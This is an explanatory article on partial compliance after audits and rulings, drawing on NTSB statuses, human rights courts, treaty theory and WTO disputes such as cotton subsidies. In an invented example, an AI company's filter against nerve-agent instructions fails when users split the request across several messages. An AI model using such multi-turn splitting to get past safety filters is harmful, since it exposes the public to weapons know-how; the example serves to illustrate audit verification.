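# Partial compliance and remediation after external audits find safety failures

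## From an adverse finding to a verified repair

An adverse finding is a formal conclusion by an outside auditor, regulator or tribunal that an organisation has failed to meet a standard or duty. Accident investigators reach such findings about aircraft makers, supervisors about banks, trade panels about governments and, more recently, researchers and testing bodies about AI developers. The organisation usually does only some of what the finding requires, does it late, or does something else instead, which political scientists call partial compliance. Full repairs and outright refusals are both rare.

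Remediation, the work of correcting a failure and its cause, follows much the same steps in every industry. The organisation first accepts the finding, disputes it or offers an explanation. If it accepts, it draws up a corrective action plan, a written list of repairs with an owner and a deadline for each, and then makes the repairs. Verification is a check by someone other than the repairer that each repair exists and works, for example by running the original test again. Closure is the formal decision that the finding needs no further action, though the failure can still come back. The *Recommendation Statuses* page of the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial chemical accidents, describes a periodic survey of major closed recommendations that checks whether the recipients still do what they agreed to do.

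The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and recommends changes, has a label for nearly every stage of this path. The NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines a recommendation as "open, acceptable" when the recipient plans an action that would comply once complete. It is "open, unacceptable" when the recipient disagrees and the board still hopes to persuade it, or when the board thinks the work is going too slowly. The board uses "closed, acceptable action" when the recipient's response indicates that it has finished the work. It uses "closed, unacceptable action" when the recipient disagrees and further letters would not change its mind, so a closed recommendation may be one that the board has given up on. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page counts 67 recommendations closed as acceptable in 2025 and 9 closed as unacceptable, so about one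 in eight of those 76 closures came without the action the board wanted. Of eight closures that the NTSB (2019) announced together, one was unacceptable, and another happened only because a newer recommendation, which was still open, had replaced the old one.

Mistakes are easier to make when organisations close their own audit findings. In an audit that Ziesing quotes in the Australian defence trade press, the national auditors found that the Department of Defence had closed two earlier recommendations too early and without independent assurance.

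In AI, the later steps of repair and retest are often missing. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies along with the work of journalists, regulators, law firms and others. It describes an AI audit in four stages: discovering a harm, choosing a standard, measuring performance, and communicating the result, with no stage for repair or retest. It found that only a subset of audits led to outcomes such as a redesign, a recall or a change of policy.

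### An invented audit with ten findings

Suppose an outside auditor examines a company that sells an AI model to chemistry laboratories and reports ten failures. Nine are administrative, such as out-of-date emergency contacts, missing training records, and an access log that nobody reads. The tenth is that the filter meant to stop the model from explaining how to make nerve agents fails whenever a user splits the request over several messages. A year later, the company announces that it has remediated 90% of the findings.

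By the company's own definition, this is true. It has fixed seven of the administrative items; the auditor has rechecked five of them, and nobody has checked the other two. For the eighth, the auditor had asked that a second engineer approve every change to the filter. The company instead has a manager read a weekly summary of changes, which the auditor has reviewed and found good enough. This is substitution, replacing one measure with another that serves the same purpose. For the ninth, the company has written an incident procedure that no employee has yet used or rehearsed. This is paper compliance, a change to the documents that leaves practice largely as it was. The company plans to address the filter next year.

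| Who counts | What counts as done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Anything it reports as finished | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| The company, once it has disputed the filter finding and dropped it from the list | Anything it reports as finished | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| The auditor, if it accepts substitutes | Repairs and substitutes it has checked | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| The auditor, if it holds to its original wording | Repairs it has checked | 5 of 10 (50%) |
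| An insurer that gives the filter 91 points of expected harm and every other finding 1 | Anything the company reports as finished | 9 of 100 points (9%) |

Everyone in the table has counted correctly, and real audit offices produce spreads almost as wide. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) followed up 32 recommendations to which the Department of Defence had agreed, and its categories work out at 15 fully implemented, 6 largely, 4 partially and 7 not at all. The success rate is 47%, 66% or 78%, depending on whether "implemented" means fully, at least largely or at least partially. The European Court of Auditors (2016) checked 44 of its recommendations to the European Commission and found 60% fully implemented, 29% in most respects, 8% in some respects and 3% not implemented. A summary of the same report gives the figure as 89%, which is the sum of the first two categories.

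An implementation rate depends just as much on which recommendations are counted. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Implementation of Recommendations*, Australian agencies had "fully or partially" implemented 67 of the 73 recommendations they had accepted, or 92%. The count left out any recommendation an agency rejected at the start, much as the company's list in the table's second row leaves out the filter. A plain count also gives a missing training record the same weight as a broken filter.

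### Who can report, restrict or order

How much pressure there is to act on a finding depends on who made it. Some external auditors can only report, so they rely on publicity and on others who have the power to act. The European Court of Auditors, for example, issued an adverse opinion on EU budget spending in its report on 2024, but the opinion does not by itself stop any payments. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems across US industries and warned that AI companies could ignore an audit's results. It also describes how the prospect of publicity can be used as leverage. The US body that inspects accounting firms gives them a reason to act quickly by keeping certain criticisms unpublished if the firm remedies them within 12 months.

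A regulator can ground an aircraft type or cap a bank's growth until it is satisfied, and each week of delay then costs the organisation money. Cases often involve both a regulator and an investigator that can only make recommendations. The US pipeline regulator, for example, is legally required to respond to recommendations from the NTSB, as the regulator's page on NTSB recommendations explains, but it does not have to agree with them.

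An adjudicator, meaning a court, panel or tribunal, decides whether someone broke a rule and can require the loser to comply. This is usually the strongest position of all within a country with working courts, but it can be weak between states. A contributor writing on E-International Relations points out that the regional human rights courts can rule and monitor but cannot force a state to carry out a judgment. States' responses to these judgments are therefore a good place to study partial compliance.

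### Partial compliance in two human rights courts

Hawkins and Jacoby (2010), in *A Comparison of the European and Inter-American Courts of Human Rights*, argued that states often stop at partial compliance and can stay there for years despite repeated efforts to move them. They objected to how many scholars wrote about partial compliance as a stage on the way to full compliance.

Hawkins and Jacoby chose two courts that work very differently, reasoning that a pattern found in both is less likely to result from either court's procedures. The Inter-American Court orders a series of specific steps and monitors them itself, often through several successive orders to the same state. Hawkins and Jacoby call this "checklist compliance". The European Court identifies a violation but leaves the remedy to the state, and the Committee of Ministers, a political body, monitors what the state does. They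 call this "delegative compliance".

Hawkins and Jacoby had compliance reports on 81 Inter-American Court cases, and coded 83% as partial compliance, 11% as complete non-compliance and 6% as full compliance. In the European Court, states complied fully in nearly 700 cases a year, but the court handed down about twice that many new judgments. By the end of 2009 more than 8,000 cases were pending, meaning that the state had lost and had not yet shown full compliance. Over 40% of these had been pending for more than two years. States closed about half of all cases each year but only about a third of the highest-profile ones. Hawkins and Jacoby also read all the leading cases from four countries and judged 85 of the 90 pending ones to be partial compliance.

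A checklist makes full compliance hard to reach, because a state that carries out five of six orders counts as only partially compliant. This must explain some of the gap between 6% in one system and hundreds of closed cases a year in the other. In Europe a case leaves the pending list once the state has complied in full, so a sample of pending cases could hardly include any full compliance. The 85 out of 90 is therefore evidence that outright refusal is rare among pending cases, but not of how common partial compliance is among all judgments.

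The study sorts what it found into four types, which can overlap:

- In a *split decision* the state does some of what the court ordered and leaves the rest.
- In *state substitution* it sidesteps the order and puts an alternative response in its place.
- In *slow motion* it moves so slowly that an observer can hardly say full compliance is occurring.
- In *ambiguous compliance amid complexity* the task itself is so demanding that the state's progress is hard to judge.

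The invented company did three of these at once. It accepted some items on the list and rejected others, substituted another measure for the approval rule, and moved slowly on the filter.

States tend to complete the easy measures and leave the important ones undone, as in the example of the filter. In the Inter-American cases, they were more likely to pay compensation than to act, and the broader the action required, the less likely they were to do anything. According to the E-International Relations article, states lag most on preventing repetition and holding perpetrators to account, which would do most for human rights. Hawkins and Jacoby also found some evidence that careful follow-up by the court raises compliance, but they left explaining the whole pattern to later work.

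### Lack of means or lack of penalty

Two rival explanations already existed in the study of treaties. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally mean to keep their agreements, though they concede that nobody can prove or disprove this. They think that states seldom set out to violate a treaty, and that most departures happen because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or the change takes time.

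Chayes and Chayes's best example of missing capacity is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Four years after it was signed, only about half the member states had fully met the requirement to report their annual consumption of chlorofluorocarbons. An expert group concluded that the great majority of the non-reporters were developing countries, most of which could not comply without technical help. Ambiguity is a less clear-cut cause, because a party can exploit it. World trade rules forbade import quotas, so when US steelmakers demanded protection, government lawyers devised an arrangement under which Japanese producers "voluntarily" limited their sales. Chayes and Chayes describe this as designing an activity to fit the letter of the obligation and leaving others to argue about the spirit.

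If they are right, the items left unfinished after an audit should mostly be those where the finding is vague, the organisation lacks skill or money, or the repair is inherently slow. The organisation should then be able to finish most of them if it gets clearer wording, technical help and enough time. *Rational Remedies* (2019) later supported the point about wording, reporting that states are more likely to comply with the Inter-American Court's reparation orders when the court states clearly what it requires. It also found that the court is less likely to be clear when the policy change it wants requires information it may not have. Auditors of complex systems may have the same difficulty describing repairs they don't understand well.

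Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states generally comply with treaties and that punishment is rare. But they argued that compliance may be high only because states choose which treaties to sign and mostly sign those that require little. Their analogy is a school board member who counts wrong notes at orchestra concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its rehearsals by 75%. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals do not matter, but the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier pieces.

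By the depth of an agreement they mean how far it moves states from the course they would otherwise have taken. A simple model of two countries cutting tariffs shows why depth matters. Each country gains for one period if it cheats, and the other then punishes it by suspending the agreement for a while. Write *g* for the one-period gain from cheating, *b* for what the cheater loses in each period of suspension, and δ for the discount factor, the weight a country gives to next period's benefits relative to this period's. A suspension of *T* periods deters cheating when

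*g* ≤ *b* (δ + δ² + … + δ^*T*).

Both *g* and *b* grow as the tariff cuts deepen, but *g* grows faster, so the suspension has to last longer. With δ = 0.95, the value Downs and colleagues use, the sum in brackets can never exceed 19, however long the suspension. In their numerical example, where tariffs start at 100%, a 5% cut needs the threat of only a two-period suspension, but even permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37%.

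Downs and colleagues drew their evidence from demanding agreements. Under the naval treaty concluded by the great powers in Washington after the First World War, the United States built two aircraft carriers of close to 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%, which vague drafting does not explain. They also noted that governments strengthened enforcement as trade rules grew more demanding. The system before the World Trade Organization had authorised retaliation only once, while authorisation under the WTO is close to automatic. Even the Montreal Protocol may have demanded less than it appears to, because most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification. But Downs and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on states being tempted to cheat, which nobody can observe directly. The arms treaties at the end of the Cold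 War made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement, and they can discount these treaties only by arguing that the Soviet collapse would have brought much of the reduction anyway.

Applied to an audit, the penalty explanation predicts that the organisation will leave undone whatever costs more to repair than to leave alone, and that a high completion rate will often mean the list was undemanding. The preference for paying compensation over changing conduct fits both explanations, since a payment is easy to understand and, for most governments, cheap. Either explanation could also apply to the invented filter. The engineers may not know how to make it follow a request across several messages, or they may know how, but the fix would slow the product down and lose customers. Lending the company three specialists would help in the first case but do very little in the second, where a fine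 or a ban on sales would work better.

### When the structure changes and the practice does not

A third possibility is that the organisation responds fully, but only on paper. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because the outside world expects them, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. A firm sets up a safety department partly because it would look negligent without one. Such structures often fit badly with daily work, so the organisation lets the work diverge from them, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. It maintains its rules, departments and reports for outsiders, while staff do the work informally.

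Decoupling need not involve fraud. Staff may be working in good faith behind a structure that does not suit the task. Outsiders such as accreditors, boards and government agencies help sustain decoupling because they often find it easier to accept credentials and procedures at face value than to inspect results. The article is theoretical and offers hypotheses to test but no measurements, so it does not show how often this happens. It does give a reason to doubt that heavier penalties always help. If a company is penalized for having no incident procedure, it will write one, and the ninth finding in the example will close without any change in practice.

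AI companies can also use an audit to look compliant. Raji and colleagues cite the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which advertised perfect accuracy under a civil liberties group's test method while it still faced legal actions over how it had collected its face data. They also note that Facebook had said it would stop discriminating in job and housing advertisements, and that only repeated audits revealed that it had not. Checking for a new policy would have missed this, because Facebook had one. Similarly, to learn whether the nerve-agent filter works, someone outside the company has to split the request over several messages again and read the model's replies.

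## How World Trade Organization members comply after losing a dispute

Unlike most audit systems, the World Trade Organization (WTO) has a formal way to test whether a repair is good enough. When a government loses a case and changes the offending law, the government that sued can ask a panel of experts to judge the new version. The procedure dates from 1995, and political scientists have used its long public record to build datasets of who complied, when and how.

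Only governments can bring cases. A panel hears the complaint, and until December 2019 either side could appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven. A ruling takes effect once the Dispute Settlement Body, in which all members sit, adopts it. Adoption is almost automatic, because only a consensus including the winner can stop it. Kucik, Peritz and Puig (2022) report in *Legalization and Compliance* that the accused government loses over 90% of cases, so nearly every ruling raises the question of compliance.

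### From recommendation to retaliation

Under Article 19 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the WTO's treaty on disputes, a panel that finds a violation recommends that the losing government bring its measure into conformity with WTO law. Panels rarely specify the new policy (Davis 2016, *Deterring Disputes*), so the government can repeal, amend or replace the measure. In this respect the WTO is closer to the European human rights system, where the state chooses the remedy, than to the Inter-American Court, which gives states checklists.

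A losing member that cannot comply immediately gets a "reasonable period of time" under Article 21.3. The two sides can agree on its length or have an arbitrator set it, and the guideline maximum is 15 months. Kucik and colleagues found that governments get an average of 335 days, or 11 months. Meanwhile, the losing member must file regular status reports with the other members.

If the two sides disagree about whether the loser has corrected the measure, a compliance panel decides under Article 21.5, with the original panellists where possible. Australia went through this process after losing to Canada over Australian restrictions on imported salmon. Yildirim's *Dispute Settlement Compliance Dataset (DISCOD)* (2019) lists the measures that governments took in response to rulings between 1995 and 2016. Its entry for this case records a new Australian quarantine policy in 1999, a successful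 challenge to that policy, and a ministerial statement in May 2000 that brought Australia into compliance.

If the loser misses the deadline for fixing the violation, Article 22 lets the winner ask for talks on compensation, which usually means lower tariffs on some of the winner's other exports. The loser does not have to offer any. If the two sides have not agreed on compensation 20 days after the deadline, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, typically by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Only the winner may retaliate, and the retaliation must be equivalent to the harm that the violation causes. The loser can have an arbitrator check the amount.

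The treaty's timetable is flawed because members are supposed to authorise retaliation within 30 days of the compliance deadline, but a compliance panel has 90 days to decide whether the losing member has complied. Governments avoid this conflict by signing a "sequencing agreement" that sets which step comes first. Indonesia and the European Union notified one on 15 June 2026, after Indonesia had requested countermeasures, according to *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

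### Why delay pays

These remedies don't cover past losses, so a country that complies by its deadline owes the winner nothing, however long the violation lasted. Suppose a country limits imports of steel pipe, which costs foreign exporters $60 million a year. The panel and the appeal take 18 months, and the country then gets the average 11 months to comply. By the deadline, the exporters have lost $145 million. If the country lifts the limit that day, they recover none of it and the country pays no penalty. If it keeps the limit for another year while a compliance panel and an arbitrator rule, the exporters lose another $60 million. Their government may begin retaliating only then, at a rate of $60 million a year.

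In the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, a country that cheats gains for one period before punishment begins. The WTO's procedure can stretch that period to three years or more, and it also limits the punishment to the current harm. Retaliation by a small economy may barely hurt a large one, so developing countries often fear they will be unable to enforce the rules, as Davis notes.

A member may comply by letting a temporary measure expire. Yildirim records that the United States let its limits on underwear from Costa Rica and on wheat gluten from Europe expire. Both count as compliance, though the protected industries had the full term of their protection.

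There are rare exceptions. Australia gave a grant to a maker of car-seat leather, lost a case over it, and terminated the grant contract in September 1999. The United States challenged this response and won. Under the settlement of July 2000, the company repaid money to the government and Australia temporarily cut tariffs on various products.

Governments comply more than these incentives might suggest. Davis argues that this is because most of them dislike being seen as rule-breakers and want other countries to keep following the rules. A government can also use a ruling as an excuse, telling an angry industry that the WTO forced it to act.

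### What speeds compliance up or slows it down

Kucik and colleagues collected 158 rulings against governments in disputes from 1995 to 2015. Governments changed their policy before the deadline in 75 of them, just under half. Compliance took 485 days on average, but the time varied widely, with a standard deviation of 586 days. The United States met its deadlines about as often as average. The EU met only 25% of its deadlines, compared with 64% for Canada and 86% for South Korea.

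The kind of measure matters a great deal. Spilker (2012), in *Compliance with WTO Dispute Rulings*, studied how long compliance took in 96 cases from disputes filed up to 2006. She used a Cox model, which can include cases that are still unresolved. It estimates a hazard, the rate at which cases still open at time *t* reach compliance:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) exp(*β*′*x*).

Here *h*₀ is the baseline rate, *x* describes the case, and *β* contains the estimated weight of each feature. The weight for agriculture is −1.95, and exp(−1.95) is about 0.14, so at any given moment an open farm dispute over a tariff or quota was 86% less likely to reach compliance than a manufacturing dispute over the same sort of measure. A manufacturing dispute over something more complex, such as a subsidy or a technical standard, was 90% less likely to reach compliance than one over a tariff or quota.

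Farm disputes over complicated measures lasted about as long as disputes that involved only farming or only complicated measures. Under Spilker's theory they should have lasted longest, because governments protect favoured industries with complicated measures that take longer to undo. The results therefore cannot show whether a government is buying time for its farmers or struggling to rewrite a food-safety law. Her other findings offer some support for both general explanations of compliance. Losers moved more slowly when the winner depended heavily on their market and so could not easily retaliate, as the penalty explanation predicts. Losers with more staff at the WTO moved faster, which suggests that capacity matters, though this result comes from an unfinished part of a working paper.

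Compliance is also harder when more people at home can block it. Peritz's page *Book and WTO Dispute Data* summarises her book *Delivering on Promises*, which argues that states are less likely to comply when domestic industries have the political power to obstruct a particular change. An agency can often rewrite its own regulation, but changing a statute requires a vote in the legislature, where an industry may need only a few allies to stall it. *The Supply Side of Compliance with the WTO*, which summarises a study of American cases, reports that the most important predictor of whether and when the United States complied was which institution had to act.

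The wording of a ruling can help a government deal with a reluctant legislature. Creamer (2016), in *Dilemmas of Delegation*, compared rulings by how far they accepted the government's measure as legitimate. When compliance required legislation, governments were more likely to comply, and complied sooner, if the ruling had upheld more of the measure. When the executive could act alone, this made no observable difference. She interprets this to mean that a partly favourable ruling gives the executive political cover for the change.

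A ruling can also provoke resistance when it extends precedent. WTO rulings formally bind only the parties to the dispute, but the Appellate Body relied heavily on its own past decisions. Kucik and colleagues classified more than 5,500 uses of precedent and found that in about 10% of them the judges had extended an earlier interpretation to a new area of law. Their model predicts on-time compliance in 51% of cases with no extensions and 23% with about seven, although the margin of error on the second figure runs from 3% to 43%.

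The main example is a Mexican complaint about "zeroing", an American method of determining whether foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices. The method treats sales at higher prices as if the difference were zero, which makes the average underpricing look larger. The Appellate Body ruled against the method by extending precedent. American steelmakers urged their government to ignore the ruling, arguing that only negotiations could create new obligations. The United States missed its deadline of 30 April 2009 and took until April 2013 to reach even a partial settlement.

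Kucik and colleagues found that judges extended precedent at similar rates in most areas of trade law, and their result held when they adjusted for which cases went to appeal. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that judges extend precedent mostly in cases that were going to be difficult anyway. The result does not contradict the evidence from the Inter-American Court that clearer orders improve compliance. Those orders specified what the state had to do, whereas WTO members objected to judges making the underlying obligation stricter than the one they had signed.

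Davis tried to determine whether WTO litigation achieves more than negotiation alone. She studied 328 trade barriers maintained by nine US trading partners, drawn from the US Trade Representative's annual reports for 1995 to 2004. The United States had filed WTO disputes over 41 of them and had only negotiated over the other 287. The reports described progress on 76% of the disputed barriers and 53% of the negotiated ones. When she compared disputed barriers with similar negotiated ones from the same partners, filing a dispute raised the chance of progress by 28 percentage points, with a margin of error from 11 to 44.

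The comparison includes disputes that the parties settled before any ruling, so it measures what a government gains by suing rather than by winning. The office that brought the cases also wrote the reports. Davis thinks the office could not have exaggerated much, because the affected industries would have told Congress if their problem remained.

### Why compliance rates differ between studies

Some of these researchers measure compliance by whether the dispute was declared over, others by whether the law changed, and others by whether trade recovered.

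| Researcher | What counts as success | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spilker | The winner officially accepts that the loser has complied | The winner may accept less than the ruling required |
| Kucik and colleagues | The loser changes its policy, with a separate test for meeting the deadline | The new policy may work much like the old one |
| Yildirim | The loser enacts a measure or, failing that, announces a settlement or compliance | The winner may reject the measure |
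| Peritz, in an article on trade flows | Trade rises above the level expected without the ruling | Trade may rise or fall for other reasons |
| Davis | US government reports describe progress | Partial progress counts as success |

According to the abstract on the blog Summary, Judgment, Peritz used a method called synthetic control, which combines data from comparable trade flows to estimate what trade would have been without the ruling. If actual trade rose above the estimate, she inferred that the loser had complied. This method can detect when a government changes its law but still keeps the goods out, though it can miss genuine compliance if, for instance, the exporters have since found other customers. She again found that having more veto players (people or bodies whose consent is needed for a policy change) made compliance less likely.

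The same dispute can count as a success in one dataset and a failure in another. Mexico lost a case over its anti-dumping duties on American corn syrup, and Yildirim lists the removal of those duties in May 2002 as compliance. Davis codes the dispute as showing no progress because the Mexican Congress had meanwhile taxed drinks sweetened with the syrup. Mexico had substituted the tax for the duties, and the United States had to bring a second case to get the tax removed.

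In another case, Indonesia complained about an American ban on clove cigarettes and eventually accepted a promise that the United States would not discriminate against Indonesia's other tobacco products. A researcher who judges compliance by what the winning country says would count this as compliance, even though Yildirim identifies no law that changed the ban.

Legal change can also be incomplete. Yildirim lists an American notice from 2002 as the measure that ended a dispute over duties on Japanese steel, but the United States was still presenting status reports on that ruling at a meeting on 24 November 2026, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Yildirim dates the EU's compliance in the dispute over hormone-treated beef to a 2003 directive, which the United States and Canada did not accept. The agenda for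 the October 2026 meeting included reports on eight rulings that members had still not implemented, according to Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026).

A compliance rate of just under 50% and a reputation for good compliance can therefore both be accurate. In Kucik and colleagues' headline figure, a government that repeals its measure a month late counts the same as one that never repeals it. Late repeal is still a failure for the exporters who lose money every month, but it is different from refusing to comply.

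### Paper compliance in China

*Paper Compliance* (Webster, 2013) reviewed how China had carried out WTO rulings and concluded that its implementation remained incomplete despite a seemingly strong record. China had changed its domestic law to accommodate the WTO, but Webster called these changes paper compliance because a new law does not guarantee a change in practice.

His objection applies to any dataset that takes its dates from official gazettes. When China lost a case over its treatment of imported car parts, for example, Yildirim recorded two customs orders that repealed the offending decree. The orders don't show how customs officers treated later shipments. A compliance panel could look into that, but only if the winner asks for one, and another round of litigation is expensive and uses up goodwill. If a member changes its rules but not its practice and nobody challenges it, the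 statistics will usually count it as having complied.

Other assessments of China are more favourable. *Does China Comply with Its WTO Obligations?* (2019), a post on a trade law blog, summarises a policy paper by researchers at the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free trade. They concluded that China was imperfect but did a reasonably good job of complying with rulings against it, and a later book by the law professor Weihuan Zhou reached a similar view. The post distinguishes this from whether China keeps its WTO commitments overall. A government can fix every measure challenged in a dispute and still keep many unchallenged ones that break the rules.

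### Appeals that nobody can hear

Since December 2019, a country that loses a dispute has been able to appeal to an Appellate Body with too few members to hear the case, which is simpler than delay or paper compliance. The United States, which accuses the body of inventing obligations, blocked new appointments as members' terms ran out. By that month only one of the seven members remained, according to *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, by Japan's trade ministry (METI), and an appeal needs three. On 24 November 2026 the United States rejected a proposal to start filling the seats, which 132 WTO members had put forward for the 102nd time.

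A government that loses a dispute can still appeal, even though the appeals tribunal has no judges. Trade lawyers call this appealing into the void. Members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, so the ruling has no legal force, and no deadline, compliance panel or authorised retaliation follows.

In September 2026, the director of the WTO's legal affairs division counted 25 appeals into the void, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Four had come in the past year, along with three resolutions and three settlements. Totals can differ depending on when the count begins. *The WTO Dispute Settlement System* (2019), published by the Washington International Trade Association, reports that 14 appeals were already pending on 7 December 2019. One was an EU appeal, filed the day before, against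 a compliance panel's finding that the EU had still not corrected its subsidies to Airbus.

Even a government with almost no defence can appeal "into the void", meaning to a WTO Appellate Body that has no members to hear the case. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) describes a Chinese complaint about American tax credits for clean energy projects that used enough American-made content. The United States did not dispute that the credits broke the rules and argued only that they protected public morals. The panel rejected this argument on 30 January 2026, and the United States appealed into the void on 23 February.

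Governments have kept filing disputes despite the paralysis of the WTO's Appellate Body. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new disputes between the start of the paralysis and October 2026. Many end in a settlement. China and Türkiye, for instance, have repeatedly asked members to delay considering a July 2026 panel report on electric vehicles while they negotiate. When the loser can block a ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case, the winner has less bargaining power than it had before 2019, so some of these settlements probably give it less than the ruling would have.

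The main substitute for the Appellate Body is the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which a group of members set up in 2020. Participants promise to take any appeal between them to arbitrators instead of to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear it. The treaty's rules on deadlines, compliance panels and retaliation apply to the arbitrators' award, so the whole procedure works again between these countries. By March 2026 the arrangement had 61 members and had resolved two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. Some losers with an agreement to arbitrate accept the panel's ruling without appealing, so the low number need not mean that the arrangement has failed. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* gives two such cases, over European steel safeguards and Costa Rican restrictions on avocados.

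Joining the appeal arbitration arrangement is voluntary, and neither the United States nor Indonesia has joined. Indonesia lost a case to the EU over its restrictions on raw materials. The EU had repeatedly invited it to join the arrangement or agree to similar arbitration for that dispute, according to the EEAS's *EU STATEMENTS AT THE DISPUTE SETTLEMENT BODY MEETING, 24 February 2026* (2026). Indonesia instead appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which is not functioning and cannot hear the case.

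## Three trade disputes in detail: cotton, export tax breaks and hormone-treated beef

In each of these disputes, the United States or the European Union lost, did less than the ruling required, and faced retaliation. The United States paid Brazil for more than three years while continuing to subsidise cotton. It gave up an export tax break only after two attempts to fix it had failed. The EU never lifted its ban on hormone-treated beef, but it let in more beef raised without hormones.

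### Cotton

Brazil complained in September 2002 that American subsidies were holding down the world price of cotton. It won before a panel in 2004 and on appeal in March 2005. Some of the subsidies were "prohibited", meaning illegal whatever their effects, as export subsidies are. The United States had to withdraw these by 1 July 2005. Others were "actionable", meaning illegal only because they harmed another country. The United States had until 21 September to withdraw these or remove the harm.

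Three kinds of support mattered most. "Step 2" payments went to American mills and exporters that used American cotton. Under the export credit guarantees, the government promised to repay lenders if foreign buyers of American farm goods defaulted, but it charged too little to cover the long-run cost. Marketing loans and counter-cyclical payments gave farmers more when prices fell, which weakened their incentive to cut planting. The table draws on *Subsidies on Upland Cotton*, a case history by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), and on a report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress.

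| Support | First repairs | Compliance ruling, 2008 | Final repairs, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 payments | Congress ended them in August 2006 | No finding | None needed |
| Export credit guarantees | Officials raised fees within a legal cap of 1% and stopped taking applications for the longest guarantees | Still an export subsidy | Shorter guarantees, with fees that reflect risk |
| Marketing loans and counter-cyclical payments | None | Still holding down the world price | Congress cut or removed them for cotton and offered insurance |

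The first repairs, which included ending Step 2, were real. The program had cost nearly $3.9 billion since 1991, and the National Cotton Council's *NCC Believes Brazil WTO Case Resolved* reports that the American industry itself urged Congress to end it. But the payments that rose as prices fell, the main cause of Brazil's complaint about the world price, continued unchanged.

Congress made another repair in 2008, while Brazil was winning the compliance case. It abolished two of the three guarantee schemes and lifted the cap on fees for the third, known as GSM-102. It also told officials to make the fees cover the scheme's costs over the "long term", which it defined as ten years or more, so the scheme could lose money for years before it had to be called a subsidy. The Congressional Research Service thought the WTO panel probably meant about two years.

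In August 2009 arbitrators set limits on how much Brazil could retaliate against the United States for not complying. Brazil could retaliate by up to $147.3 million a year for the domestic cotton subsidies, plus an amount for GSM-102 that would be recalculated annually using a formula. The total for the first year was $829.3 million. Brazil planned to impose $591 million through higher tariffs and the rest by suspending American intellectual property rights. It had argued that tariffs alone would hurt its own economy more than they hurt American exporters. The arbitrators allowed it to retaliate outside trade in goods only once the total passed a threshold.

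The tariffs were due to take effect on 7 April 2010. Days earlier, the two governments agreed on an alternative, and the United States began paying $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazil's cotton industry. This amount equalled the retaliation that the arbitrators had allowed for the domestic subsidies. The two governments also agreed to meet regularly and to raise the GSM-102 fees as use of the scheme grew.

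Both governments had good reasons to prefer payments to tariffs. Tariffs on American goods would have given Brazil's cotton growers nothing, and Brazilian manufacturers feared paying more for the American inputs they needed. American exporters feared losing a growing market. The US administration could not abolish the farm subsidies itself. Congress normally changes them only when it passes a new farm bill, every few years, and the payments gave the administration time to wait for the next one.

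Cotton growers elsewhere fared much worse. Benin and Chad had joined the case as third parties, so they could submit arguments but had no right to retaliate. The panel had found that the subsidies lowered the world price, so farmers in both countries were presumably earning less. Ending the subsidies would have helped every foreign grower, whereas the payments helped Brazil's growers without changing the world price. The fund could support cotton projects in other developing countries, but nobody had to compensate farmers there for their losses.

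The United States also changed GSM-102 in a way that reduced the penalty more than the subsidy. In 2010 it barred Brazilian banks from the scheme and stopped third-country banks from using it to finance exports to Brazil. The arbitrators' formula treated guaranteed loans in Brazil as especially harmful to Brazilian farmers, so these changes sharply reduced the retaliation Brazil could threaten. Total use of the scheme was still higher than in 2008. The change may have helped Brazil's farmers, but it did not help farmers in other countries who competed with the same guaranteed exports.

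A government can also stop paying. Members of the House of Representatives tried and failed several times in 2011 to end the payments. In September 2013 the Department of Agriculture cut the monthly instalment from $12.3 million to $4.9 million, citing automatic budget cuts, and in October it stopped paying altogether, having paid about $496 million in total.

Congress passed the new farm bill in February 2014, and the governments settled that October. USTR's *United States and Brazil Reach Agreement to End WTO Cotton Dispute* (2014) announced a final payment of $300 million in exchange for Brazil giving up its right to retaliate. This brought the total payments to about $796 million, slightly less than the retaliation Brazil could have imposed in the first year alone. The two sums are not directly comparable, because cotton growers do not receive the value of a tariff increase.

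Brazil also promised not to challenge American cotton subsidies again until the end of September 2018, so for four years it could not ask a panel whether subsidies under the new insurance scheme still held down the world price. The dispute closed because Brazil agreed to close it, and no outside body had tested the final remedy.

### Export tax breaks

American companies could reduce their tax by exporting through a foreign sales corporation, a subsidiary abroad whose profits were partly exempt. The EU challenged this arrangement in 1997. USTR's *Tax Treatment for “Foreign Sales Corporations”* records that the Appellate Body confirmed in February 2000 that the arrangement was a prohibited export subsidy. The judges stressed that they were not telling the United States what kind of tax system to have, so Congress was free to design a replacement.

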